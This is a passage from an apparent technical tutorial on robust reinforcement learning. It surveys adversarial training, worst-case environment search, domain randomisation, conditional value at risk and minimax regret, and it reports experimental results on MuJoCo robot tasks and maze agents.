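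M2TD3 had a higher worst-case score than domain randomisation on four of the five tasks: 2,640 against 1,790 on Hopper, 830 against 230 on the pendulum, 114 against 60 on a swimming robot and 4,260 against 3,610 on Walker. On HalfCheetah it scored slightly lower, at 10,700 against 11,200. With only five training runs per method, the Hopper and Walker differences are within run-to-run variation. M3DDPG, whose critic assumes an adversary that can change at every step, came close to M2-DDPG or beat it on four of the five tasks, though it had done much worse when the parameter stayed fixed.

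## Learned adversaries and searches for the worst environment

M2TD3's force experiment, in which a network pushes the robot at every step, derives from an older method called RARL. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats any difference between the simulator and reality as an extra force. High friction, for example, acts like a force at the contact points that opposes the motion. Pinto and colleagues reasoned that a policy trained against well-chosen forces should also tolerate wrong values of mass and friction, without anyone having to list those quantities and their ranges.

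### A game between two policies

In RARL the adversary is a second policy network. At every step both networks observe the state. The agent chooses its motor commands, the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator applies both. The agent then receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r.

The designer decides where the forces act and how large they can be. In Hopper the adversary pushes the foot, and in HalfCheetah it pushes the torso and both feet. The limit on the force plays the part of the uncertainty set, and a limit of zero gives ordinary training. Training alternates between two phases:

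1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the agent for several rounds.
2. Hold the agent fixed and train the adversary for several rounds on the negated reward.

Some of the learned forces are easy to interpret. When the cart under an inverted pendulum is still and the pole has begun to tilt, the adversary pushes the pole further over. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is upright, the adversary pushes the pole in the direction of travel. The cart must then speed up further to keep the pole from falling, and may run out of track.

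Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts. With no disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah against 5,093 for ordinary training, and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker. Scores on Hopper, the pendulum and a swimming robot were nearly the same. Robust training therefore lowered the best policies' scores little, if at all, under nominal conditions. When mass and friction changed at test time, the RARL policies kept more of their return for most combinations of the two.

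Those tests measure transfer, because the adversary never changed mass or friction during training. Making Hopper's torso one kilogram heavier adds about 10 newtons of downward force there, but the adversary pushes only the foot. Good results at a new mass are encouraging but do not give a lower bound on the return over a range of masses.

### Blending the adversary's action with the agent's

Pinto and colleagues also considered giving the adversary the agent's own controls, like a driving instructor and a student fighting over a dual-control car. They thought this too limited. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, nevertheless built a method on it. If the agent chooses action a and the adversary a′, the simulator carries out

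ā = (1 − δ)a + δa′

With motor commands between −1 and 1 and δ = 0.1, a command of 0.8 can end up anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82. The designer only has to choose δ and doesn't need to list the places where the adversary can push.

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, point out that the blend covers only changes in dynamics that a different action could have produced. It covers a motor that delivers slightly too little torque, but it may not cover a sideways shove if no motor can push the robot in that direction.

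### A new worst case at every step

In both methods the adversary chooses again at every step. M3DDPG does the same with a simulator parameter ω. Li and colleagues designed it in 2019 for games with several agents. With only an agent and an adversary it reduces to standard robust reinforcement learning, as Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024), in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, note. In that case its critic learns to satisfy

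Q(s, a, ω) = r_ω(s, a) + γ E[ min over ω′ of Q(s′, μ(s′), ω′) ]

M2TD3's critic has the same ω on both sides, while M3DDPG's critic looks for a new worst value after every step.

In the earlier wind example, M2TD3's critic would assign Route A a value of 1 under either constant wind. M3DDPG's critic would assign it a value of 0 because the worst case in its estimate includes a change of wind between the two states, so the agent would take Route B even if the real wind never changed.

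### When the adversary is too strong

If the adversary can always knock the robot over, the agent's actions don't affect its return, so it can't learn from them. Pinto and colleagues warn that large forces cause problems even when the agent can still withstand them, because they bias which states the agent visits in training and make learning unstable. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, add that when a system is hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy. Training against that adversary can even make the policy less robust.

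The simplest remedy is to reduce the maximum force the adversary can apply. A curriculum starts with a low maximum and raises it as the policy improves. With either method, the designer has to guess how much force a competent policy could withstand without yet having one to test. Zhai and colleagues instead constrain the training, aiming to keep the system stable throughout.

Instability can arise even in a linear system with exact gradients. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the state is a single number:

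x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t − 0.45u_t − 0.15w_t

The agent chooses u = −Kx and the adversary chooses w = −Lx, so each step multiplies the state x by 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L. The agent minimises the sum of x² + u² − 2.07w² over time, and the adversary maximises it. The last term penalises the adversary for large actions.

If the agent starts at K = −4.6 and there is no adversary, each step multiplies the state by 0.63, so the system is stable. When training brings the adversary to L ≈ 2.47, this factor reaches 1 and the state no longer shrinks. The adversary's gain per step still exceeds the penalty for its effort, so its total gain grows without limit and it has no best response. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient steps lead into the unstable region even with a step size of 10⁻¹⁰.

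A better starting policy, K = −6.6, does have a best response, L ≈ −2.56. But if the agent then trains long enough against that fixed adversary, the agent makes the system unstable. The adversary's effort is subtracted from the agent's cost, so the agent can lower its cost indefinitely by letting the state persist and the adversary keep pushing. K moves towards about −2.92. Without the adversary, the state would then grow by 38% per step.

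As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose starting from a policy that keeps the system stable even under the worst attack, and training the adversary to its best response before every small policy step. They prove that every policy during training then remains robustly stable and that training converges to the equilibrium. Training both the policy and the adversary in long phases instead approximates alternating best responses, which diverged in the earlier two-variable example. For a linear system, a standard convex program can check whether a starting policy meets the stability requirement, but no comparable test exists for neural-network policies on nonlinear robots.

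### Overfitting to one opponent

A policy can also learn to beat only one particular adversary. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it from the north or the south. A deterministic adversary always pushes the same way in a given state, so the robot learns to lean into the push and may topple when the push stops. Adding Gaussian noise to the adversary's force helps little. If the noise is small, the robot can still lean against the average push, and if it is large, the pushes tend to cancel out. Neither the deterministic nor the noisy adversary prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind that could come from either side.

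RAP trains several adversaries and picks one at random for each episode. Each adversary learns only from its own episodes. If the policy adapts too closely to one of them, another can increase its reward by pushing in a different direction. The objective doesn't require the adversaries to differ, so their variety comes only from random initial weights and noisy gradients.

In the experiments, each adversary adds at most 0.25 to motor commands that range from −1 to 1. The simulator clips the agent's command and the adversary's separately. Clipping their sum would let the agent cancel the adversary by keeping its own command at the limit.

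Vinitsky and colleagues checked for overfitting by testing policies against adversaries from other training runs. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs with the same force limit. Policies trained against three adversaries did well against both their own adversaries and those from other runs. The high return at the end of single-adversary training was therefore a poor estimate of worst-case return.

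The team also tested the policies with altered friction on individual body parts. The table gives returns averaged over eight such tests and ten training runs.

| Task | No adversary | 1 adversary | 3 adversaries | 5 adversaries | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

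The population helps a great deal on Hopper, moderately on HalfCheetah and hardly at all on Ant. Domain randomisation does best on two tasks, but it had the advantage of training on the friction range the team used to build the tests. On HalfCheetah, it did poorly with friction multipliers from 0.1 to 0.9 but was the most robust method when the team trained and tested with multipliers from 0.5 to 1.5.

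On Hopper, robustness peaked at about three adversaries. Total training was the same for every population size, so each adversary in a larger population got less of it. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that this explains the decline but did not establish it. They also leave open whether a population is needed, or whether a single adversary would do as well if it had an extra random input that let it choose a side at the start of each episode.

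RAP maximises the average return over its adversaries, while M2TD3 trains against the worst of its candidate environments. RAP's tests also report averages, so they show better generalisation but do not measure the worst case over mass and friction.

### Escaping false solutions with noise

Gradient methods can also stop at points that are not solutions at all. Kamalaruban and colleagues illustrate this with

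f(θ, ω) = θ²ω² − θω

where the policy θ maximises f, the adversary ω minimises it, and both lie between −2 and 2. The solution is θ = ω = 0. However, f also equals (θω − ½)² − ¼, so both slopes are zero wherever θω = ½. At those points f takes its lowest possible value, −¼. The adversary has done as well as it can, and any small change to θ would help the policy. Gradient ascent stops there anyway, because the slope is zero.

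Starting from θ = ω = 1, ascent-descent with very small steps ends on this curve, at about θ = 1.37 and ω = 0.37. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that every start with θω above ½ leads to the curve. Methods that rescale the steps using second derivatives also fail.

Their alternative is to look for a mixed strategy, in which each side draws its parameters from a probability distribution. Langevin dynamics approximates such draws by adding Gaussian noise ξ to every gradient step:

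θ ← θ + η ∇_θ J + √(2η) ε ξ

The adversary's update has the same form with the sign of the gradient reversed. The factor ε sets the amount of noise and shrinks during training. In the example, the noise moves θ and ω off the curve to points where the slopes are not zero. With η = 0.1 and ε = 1, two steps from the point above lower the expected value of θω from 0.5 to about 0.486, a small move towards the solution.

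For robots, the method combines these updates with action blending at δ = 0.1. The experiments used eight MuJoCo tasks, with five training runs each, and varied mass and friction during testing. The noisy method was generally more robust than two noise-free gradient methods. It also handled the inverted pendulum, on which the original action-robust method had failed.

Two details complicate the game-theoretic explanation. The algorithm keeps a running average of the parameters and returns one policy, so the final agent does not play a mixed strategy. In a separate experiment, the team removed the adversary and added the same noise to ordinary training. The resulting policies were about as robust as those from noise-free adversarial training, or more so. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the noise.

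### Incremental worst-case search

Zouitine and colleagues remove the opponent altogether. Their method, incremental worst-case search (IWOCS), trains in one fixed environment at a time with an ordinary algorithm, while a separate search picks the next environment:

1. Train a policy and a critic in one environment, such as the nominal model.
2. For every state and action, take the lowest value that any critic trained so far assigns. The candidate policy chooses the action for which this lowest value is highest.
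3. Search Ω for the environment in which the candidate policy has the lowest return.
4. If that return matches the value predicted in step 2, stop. Otherwise train a new policy and critic in that environment, add them to the collection, and go back to step 2.

Consider the earlier example in which the return is 4 − (θ − ω)² and both variables lie between −1 and 1. Ascent-descent with a single candidate ended at θ = 1, the worst possible policy. IWOCS, starting from ω = 0, proceeds as follows:

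| Round | Environments so far | Candidate θ | Predicted return | Actual worst return | Worst ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 (tied with −1) |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.75 | −1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 or −1; stop |

The method finds the best policy in three rounds, but an episode in this example lasts only one step. In longer episodes, each critic estimates the return of an agent that goes on to act optimally for that critic's environment, as though it knew ω, so the predicted return can be too high. This prediction can only fall as the collection grows, so it converges, though not necessarily to the right value. The method's justification also relies on max-min equalling min-max, which holds for rectangular sets, but the MuJoCo parameter ranges are not rectangular.

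The deep-learning version trains each policy with soft actor-critic. It searches with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples settings and concentrates on the most damaging ones. Critics are unreliable in states they were not trained on, so the method also trains a network for each environment to predict the next state. It ignores a critic when the corresponding network mispredicts the latest step. If it ignores every critic, it uses a policy trained with domain randomisation.

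Besides catching unfamiliar states, this filter probably gives the agent a short memory that carries information about ω, which helps when ω is fixed. If the robot moves as a light robot would, the network trained on a heavy robot mispredicts, and the filter drops the heavy robot's critic.

Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS on the 11 tasks from Tanabe and colleagues that have two or three uncertain parameters. They scaled the worst-case scores so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1. IWOCS averaged 1.88 with CMA-ES and 2.04 with a grid search in its place. Domain randomisation averaged 0.70.

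| Task | 2 parameters: CMA-ES | 2 parameters: grid | 3 parameters: CMA-ES | 3 parameters: grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.75 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Hopper | 6.34 | 6.52 | 4.64 | 4.94 |
| HumanoidStandup | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| InvertedPendulum | 2.82 | 2.82 | not tested | not tested |
| Walker | 1.23 | 1.34 | 2.10 | 2.33 |

Most of the lead comes from the two Hopper tasks, without which the CMA-ES version averages 1.08, barely above M2TD3. The absolute gains on Hopper and the pendulum are still large. With two parameters, the worst-case return rises from 533 to roughly 2,260 on Hopper and from 356 to nearly the maximum of 1,000 on the pendulum. IWOCS also had a higher average return than domain randomisation on nine of the 11 tasks, which is surprising for a worst-case method and fits the idea that it partly identifies which environment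 it is in. IWOCS uses soft actor-critic while the other methods use TD3 or DDPG, which may account for some of the difference.

On Ant with two parameters, the CMA-ES version of IWOCS did worse than ordinary training. The grid version also fell far short of M2TD3, so a poor search cannot be the whole explanation. Zouitine and colleagues point to the very wide ranges of mass and friction. The worst Ant environments have almost no mass or friction, which makes the robot move so chaotically that soft actor-critic may not learn a good policy or critic. That would hurt IWOCS, which depends on ordinary training succeeding in each bad environment separately.

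The search can also stop too early. On HumanoidStandup with two parameters, the first search found the same setting in all ten runs, with a return of 56,700. In four runs, the next search found that setting again after the policy had trained on it, and the method stopped with the worst case unchanged. The other six runs continued and ended with returns between about 69,000 and 75,000.

### Adverse dynamics from learned models

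Forces and parameter searches both need a simulator that the designer can modify. A model learned from recorded episodes can instead generate the adverse experience itself. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a plausible trajectory remains. Their method, AD-RRL, repeats four steps:

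1. Run the current policy in the training environment and store the trajectories.
2. Train the diffusion model on them, along with a network that predicts a trajectory's return.
3. Generate new trajectories, shifting the states at every denoising step in the direction that lowers the predicted return. Adjust the actions so that they remain consistent with the current policy.
4. Train the policy on the generated trajectories.

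A parameter α limits the adversary's shifts so that no trajectory becomes more than 1/α times as likely as it would be without guidance. With α = 0.1, a trajectory can become at most ten times as likely. The limit applies to the whole trajectory, so the adversary can concentrate its shifts on a few critical moments.

Reweighting the trajectories of a nearly deterministic simulator would never produce the motion of a heavier robot. But the learned model also gives some probability to trajectories close to the simulator's, so guidance can produce motions that slightly violate the training physics. This may be why the method helps at all when the simulator's parameters are wrong.

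Foffano and colleagues trained policies on five MuJoCo tasks at the default physics for 1.5 million steps. Under the same physics, AD-RRL scored 4,358 on Walker, against 3,489 for PolyGRAD, the unguided method it extends. On Hopper, AD-RRL scored 3,280 and PolyGRAD 3,347. The Walker difference is less than two standard errors, but there is no sign that training for robustness lowered performance at the default physics. When they changed mass, friction, gravity or motor strength, AD-RRL usually kept a higher return than the other methods.

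The comparison with M2TD3 is less informative because M2TD3 probably did not train well in this setup. It scored only 362 on the default Hopper, while its average over the uncertainty set in Tanabe and colleagues' Hopper tasks was between 850 and 2,680.

Similar methods learn from a fixed dataset without further interaction. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes several in a library of 17 robust algorithms. RAMBO adjusts its learned dynamics model to worsen the policy's performance while still fitting the data. ROMB trains against adverse transitions from an ensemble of models, and PLR-PVL searches an ensemble of generative models for bad but plausible futures.

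Keeping these adversaries plausible under the data stops them from becoming absurdly strong, but it also limits the conditions they can prepare a policy for. In some tests, AD-RRL's return dropped when the physics changed drastically, although it stayed above the other methods' returns. Foffano and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model rarely generates the relevant trajectories, which are implausible under the training dynamics.

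## Objectives between the average and the worst case

The methods described so far look for the worst environment in Ω and train against it. This can backfire if no policy does well in that environment. Several other objectives reduce the problem by weighting the environments differently.

### When no policy can succeed

Suppose the table of three floor frictions had a fourth setting, wet ice, on which policies A, B and C all score 0. All three would then have a worst-case return of 0, so max-min would rank them equally, although their returns on the low-friction floor range from 20 to 60. If A scored 1 on the ice and the others still scored 0, max-min would choose A however rare the ice is, even though B scores 40 points more than A on the low-friction floor.

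*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an even smaller example with two settings. One policy scores 0 in both, and another scores 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Max-min selects the first policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1.

A hopeless setting leaves the agent nothing to learn from, as does an overly strong adversary. Dennis and colleagues trained Hopper against an adversary that adds torques to its joints. Over 300 iterations, they raised the limit on the adversary's strength from 10% to 100% of the agent's. After that, the adversary could make the task impossible, and the agent's return stayed at zero for the rest of training.

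### Reasons to keep the worst case

A designer could leave the ice out of Ω, but hopeless settings are hard to recognise in advance when several parameters interact, as mass and friction do in the Ant tasks.

The worst case also matters, because extra speed on a dry floor does not make up for a fall that destroys the robot or injures someone. The reward can include a large penalty for falling, but the average return then depends on how often the robot falls, which may be unknown. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) point out in *EPOpt* that robust control typically assumes no distribution over models. He and Xu (2026) conclude in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* that conservatism helps when the target system is unknown and failure would have serious consequences, and otherwise sacrifices performance unnecessarily.

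Maximizing average return can also miss a safe policy, whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the settings. In another example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy scores 75 in each of five settings. Five specialist policies each score 0 in a different setting and 100 in the other four. If 75 counts as success, only the first policy succeeds in every setting. But for any probabilities, the specialists' expected returns average 80, so at least one specialist has a higher expected return than the safe policy.

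The safe policy is the max-min choice here, provided the agent cannot randomise between specialists. Picking a specialist at random for each episode gives an expected return of 80 in every setting, so that mixture scores higher than the safe policy under max-min, even though it fails in one episode out of five.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation maximises the average return, E_{ω∼p}[ J_ω(π) ]. The simulator draws ω for each episode from a distribution p on Ω, often uniform over a range for each parameter, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy. Training involves no adversary or inner minimisation, so it is as stable as the ordinary algorithm allows.

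He and Xu trace the method's use in deep learning to Tobin and colleagues, who in 2017 trained an object detector on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. A year later, Peng and colleagues randomised physical quantities, including mass, friction, damping and delay, for a robot that pushes objects.

The designer still has to choose the ranges. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI introduced in 2019, starts with narrow ranges and widens them as the policy improves. It tests the policy with one parameter at the edge of its range, then moves the edge outwards if the policy does well and inwards if it does badly. This makes training unlikely to spend much time on settings that are far too hard for the policy. However, the final ranges reflect what the policy can handle, and the real system may still lie outside them.

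A simple bound shows what a good average implies for one particular real system. Define the regret of a policy at ω as its shortfall from the best policy for that setting:

G_ω(π) = max over π′ of J_ω(π′) − J_ω(π)

Regret is never negative. If the real system corresponds to a setting ω* with probability p(ω*), then

G_ω*(π) ≤ E_{ω∼p}[ G_ω(π) ] / p(ω*)

because one term of a sum of non-negative terms cannot exceed the whole sum. Policy A has regrets of 40, 0 and 0 at the three friction levels, an average of 13.3. With equal probabilities the bound is 3 × 13.3 = 40, which is exactly A's regret on the low-friction floor. For a continuous parameter, each single value has probability zero, so a useful bound also requires nearby settings to give similar returns.

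The bound is most useful when the policy has memory. In the earlier example with 100 steps and a constant wind from one of two directions, a policy that tosses a coin at every step has an average regret of 50, so the bound is 100, which is the largest regret possible. The policy that remembers the first wind has an average regret of 0.5, so its regret cannot exceed 1 under either wind. Domain randomisation can therefore transfer very well if the policy can identify ω quickly and the real setting is reasonably likely under p. If the real setting has a probability of only 0.001, the policy's regret there may be as much as 1,000 times the average.

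### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk is the mean return over the worst fraction α of settings:

max over π of E_{ω∼p}[ J_ω(π) | J_ω(π) ≤ y_α(π) ]

Here y_α(π) is the return that the policy fails to exceed in a fraction α of the settings. The objective is the ordinary average when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 0.

If the three friction levels are equally likely and α = 2/3, the objective is the mean over the two worst settings. This is 60 for A, 62.5 for B and 65 for C, so C is best. C remains best for any α between about 0.58 and 0.83, while B is best below that range and A above it.

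A setting where every policy scores 0 can still change how the policies rank. If the ice is added to the other three floors and all four are equally likely, B narrowly overtakes C at α = 2/3, because the ice makes up part of the worst fraction. At α = 1/4 or less, the ice makes up all of it and the three policies tie at 0.

EPOpt applies this objective to neural-network policies. Each iteration has four steps:

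1. Draw 240 simulator settings from p and run one episode at each.
2. Find the return below which a fraction α of the episodes fall.
3. Discard the episodes with higher returns.
4. Update the policy on the remaining episodes with an ordinary policy-gradient method.

With α = 0.1, only 24 of the 240 episodes contribute to the update. Starting with a small α made learning unstable, probably because the policy had few good episodes to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first 100 iterations and the chosen α for the last 100. The formula ranks settings by their expected return, but the algorithm ranks individual episodes, so an unlucky episode at an easy setting can count among the worst. EPOpt therefore also guards against some of the randomness within a setting.

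The team trained Hopper policies with random torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, and tested them on a grid of settings. The mass ranged from 3 to 9. The last row of the table shows results for a policy trained only at the mean setting.

| Fraction α | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
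| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |
| Mean setting only | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 reduces the mean return by 5% and more than doubles the 10th percentile. Lowering it further to 0.05 reduces the mean return by another 174 points and raises the 5th percentile by only 44. Most of the gain in mean return over the last row comes from randomising the settings at all, since plain averaging already nearly doubles that row's mean return.

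Another test fixed the torso mass at 6 during training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training had varied the mass too.

Soft M2TD3, with its weighted average over candidates, is another compromise of this kind.

### Risk aversion as robustness

Conditional value at risk requires probabilities, but it also protects against errors in them. Grand-Clément gives the general result behind this, which for a distribution over simulator settings becomes

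CVaR_α(π) = min over q of Σ q(ω) J_ω(π), where 0 ≤ q(ω) ≤ p(ω)/α and Σ q(ω) = 1

The adversary replaces p with a distribution q, but cannot make any setting more than 1/α times as likely as under p. With three equally likely settings and α = 2/3, no setting's probability can exceed 1/2, so the adversary assigns 1/2 to each of the two worst. If α = 0.1, the objective is still a lower bound on the average return even if the designer has underestimated the probabilities of some settings by a factor of ten.

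This is a special case of a broader theorem about coherent risk measures, which score a random return and satisfy four conditions. Improving every outcome never lowers the score, adding a constant to the return adds the same constant to the score, scaling the return scales the score by the same factor, and a mixture of two returns never scores lower than the same mixture of their scores. Every such measure equals the worst expected return over some convex set of distributions. Without the scaling condition, the adversary may choose any distribution, but it minimizes the expected return plus a penalty that depends on its choice.

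The term −β log Σ p₀(s′) exp(−x(s′)/β) in the earlier formula for the Kullback-Leibler ball is an example. It is known as the entropic risk measure, and its penalty is β per unit of divergence.

The same equivalence applies to randomness within an episode, but there it matters when the agent applies the risk measure. Applying conditional value at risk once, to the total return, lets the adversary multiply each trajectory's probability by at most 1/α. AD-RRL places the same limit on its diffusion model. Under this limit, distorting the probabilities in one state leaves less room to distort them later, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the ordinary robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

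Applying the measure again at every step restores the equation. The adversary may then choose any next-state distribution with p(s′) ≤ P₀(s, a, s′)/α, which gives an sa-rectangular set. But this limit applies separately at each step, so with α = 0.5 the adversary can make a ten-step trajectory up to 1,024 times as likely, compared with a factor of 2 when the measure is applied once. The score can also depend on when rewards arrive, even if the distribution of the total return is the same. Grand-Clément notes that, under fairly general assumptions, the expectation and the worst possible outcome are the only coherent measures that avoid this problem.

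EPOpt reweights simulator settings, some of which have a heavier torso, so it can prepare a policy for a heavier robot. Reweighting next states in a nearly deterministic simulator cannot do this.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

min over π of max over ω in Ω of [ max over π′ of J_ω(π′) − J_ω(π) ]

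The best returns at low, medium and high friction are 60, 100 and 110. Policy A falls short of these by at most 40, B by at most 45 and C by at most 20, so C has the smallest maximum regret. Adding the ice does not change this, because all policies do equally well there and so have zero regret.

| Objective | A | B | C | Choice | Choice with ice added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 76.7 | 65.0 | 73.3 | A | A |
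| Mean of the worst two-thirds | 60 | 62.5 | 65 | C | B |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 40 | 45 | 20 | C | C |
| Worst-case return | 20 | 60 | 45 | B | Tie |

Minimax regret guarantees a return within 20 points of the best at every friction level, but it does not guarantee a fixed minimum return. If a return below 50 meant a broken robot, C would be a bad choice because it scores 45 on the low-friction floor.

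Minimax regret's choice can also depend on a policy that nobody would use. Suppose we add a specialist D, which scores 10, 20 and 150 at the three friction levels. D's largest regret is 80, so minimax regret does not choose it. But D raises the best return at high friction to 150, which raises C's largest regret to 60 and leaves A's at 40. Minimax regret therefore now chooses A. Max-min does not have this problem, because a policy's worst-case return does not depend on the other policies available.

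For a neural network, the best return at each setting is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, has three networks: the protagonist, which is the policy the designer wants, an antagonist that attempts the same tasks, and an adversary that designs the environments. Each round works as follows:

1. The adversary generates an environment.
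2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in it.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible environment, because both agents fail. If the reward includes a bonus for finishing quickly, the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest environment that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. As the protagonist improves, the environments have to become harder. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist's policy achieves minimax regret if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist respond optimally as a team, but they do not prove that training reaches such an equilibrium.

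The experiments with PAIRED used grid worlds in which the agent sees only its surroundings and has to find a goal. After training, PAIRED agents solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40% of trials and a maze in 18%. Agents trained against a max-min adversary solved the labyrinth in 10% of trials and never solved the maze, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither. In the Hopper experiment, the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible even after the limit on the adversary's strength reached its maximum, and the resulting policy performed better than the max-min policy with new masses and friction levels.

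### Regret that no policy can remove

Minimax regret has its own version of the hopeless setting. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is choose each side with equal probability, which gives an expected return of 0 and therefore a regret of 1 in both mazes.

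Suppose Ω also contains ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that never solves one has a regret of at most 0.9 there. The largest regret is still 1, so learning the ordinary mazes does not improve the objective, and an ideal adversary shows the agent only T-mazes.

The same problem can arise with hidden physical parameters. The regret at each friction level compares the policy with the best policy for that level, which is in effect chosen with knowledge of the friction. If the robot has to commit to a movement before it can sense the friction, no single policy can match the best policy at every level.

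Beukman and colleagues address this problem in stages. They first find a minimax regret policy and fix its behaviour in every situation that can occur in the highest-regret environments. They then minimise the largest regret over the remaining environments and repeat. Each stage keeps the original minimax regret guarantee and never raises the largest regret among the remaining environments. The method helps only if the agent's observations eventually distinguish the remaining environments from the T-mazes. It is also infeasible in practice to continue until the adversary has sampled every environment.

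### Which goal the policy learns

The choice of objective can affect which goal a policy learns to pursue, as well as how well it pursues it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" works almost as well as "go to the cheese". A mouse that learns to go to the corner will navigate there competently even when the cheese is elsewhere, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

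In some mazes, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can do badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if such mazes make up at most a fraction ε of training and returns lie between 0 and 1, some policy within ε of the best average return pursues the wrong goal. This agrees with the bound for domain randomisation, which gives no guarantee for a setting once the average regret is as large as that setting's probability.

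By contrast, any policy within ε of the minimax regret optimum is also within ε of the best return under every distribution over the mazes. This guarantee depends on the mouse seeing the whole maze, which allows one policy to have zero regret in every maze. When part of the environment is hidden, a weaker version holds that allows for the regret no policy can avoid.

The experiments use the corner task, a task in which the cheese usually lies on a dish, and a task in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. In the last task, keys are scarce in most training mazes and plentiful in the tests, where a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time collecting them. The team varied the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10% and compared domain randomisation with two methods that store high-regret mazes for training. One of these, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the stored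 mazes.

Policies trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of the training mazes were revealing. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. Policies trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal in the corner task at 1%. When ACCEL could compute each maze's best possible return exactly, its policies were robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested.

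Exact regret is rarely available outside such small worlds. Practical methods estimate the best return from the highest score so far in the same maze. In the key task, agents rarely got high scores in revealing mazes by chance, so the estimates were biased, and ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The regret-based methods also took about twice as long to train. In the dish task, however, domain randomisation was still less robust at the lowest shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

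When the training distribution contained no revealing mazes, the regret-based methods also failed, unless ACCEL's edits could move the cheese. The approach also depends on the reward being correct in the rare mazes, which a designer may never have examined.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested max-min training by storing the mazes with the lowest returns. In the corner task, for most of the shares tested, about 80% of the stored mazes were impossible, typically because walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. About 18% of randomly generated mazes with the cheese in the corner are impossible. The resulting policies performed badly even in ordinary mazes with the cheese in the corner.

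## Choosing the uncertainty set

Max-min training on the mazes failed because Ω included impossible mazes. Besides excluding these, a designer has to include the real system in Ω, because otherwise the max-min value is not guaranteed to be a lower bound on the real return.

In an invented example, a delivery robot falls and earns nothing if its speed in metres per second exceeds twice the floor's friction coefficient. Otherwise its return is 50 times its speed. The real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.6, so the best possible return is 60.

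| Friction values in Ω | Max-min speed | Worst-case return over Ω | Real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.4 | 70 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1.0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 | 10 | 10 |

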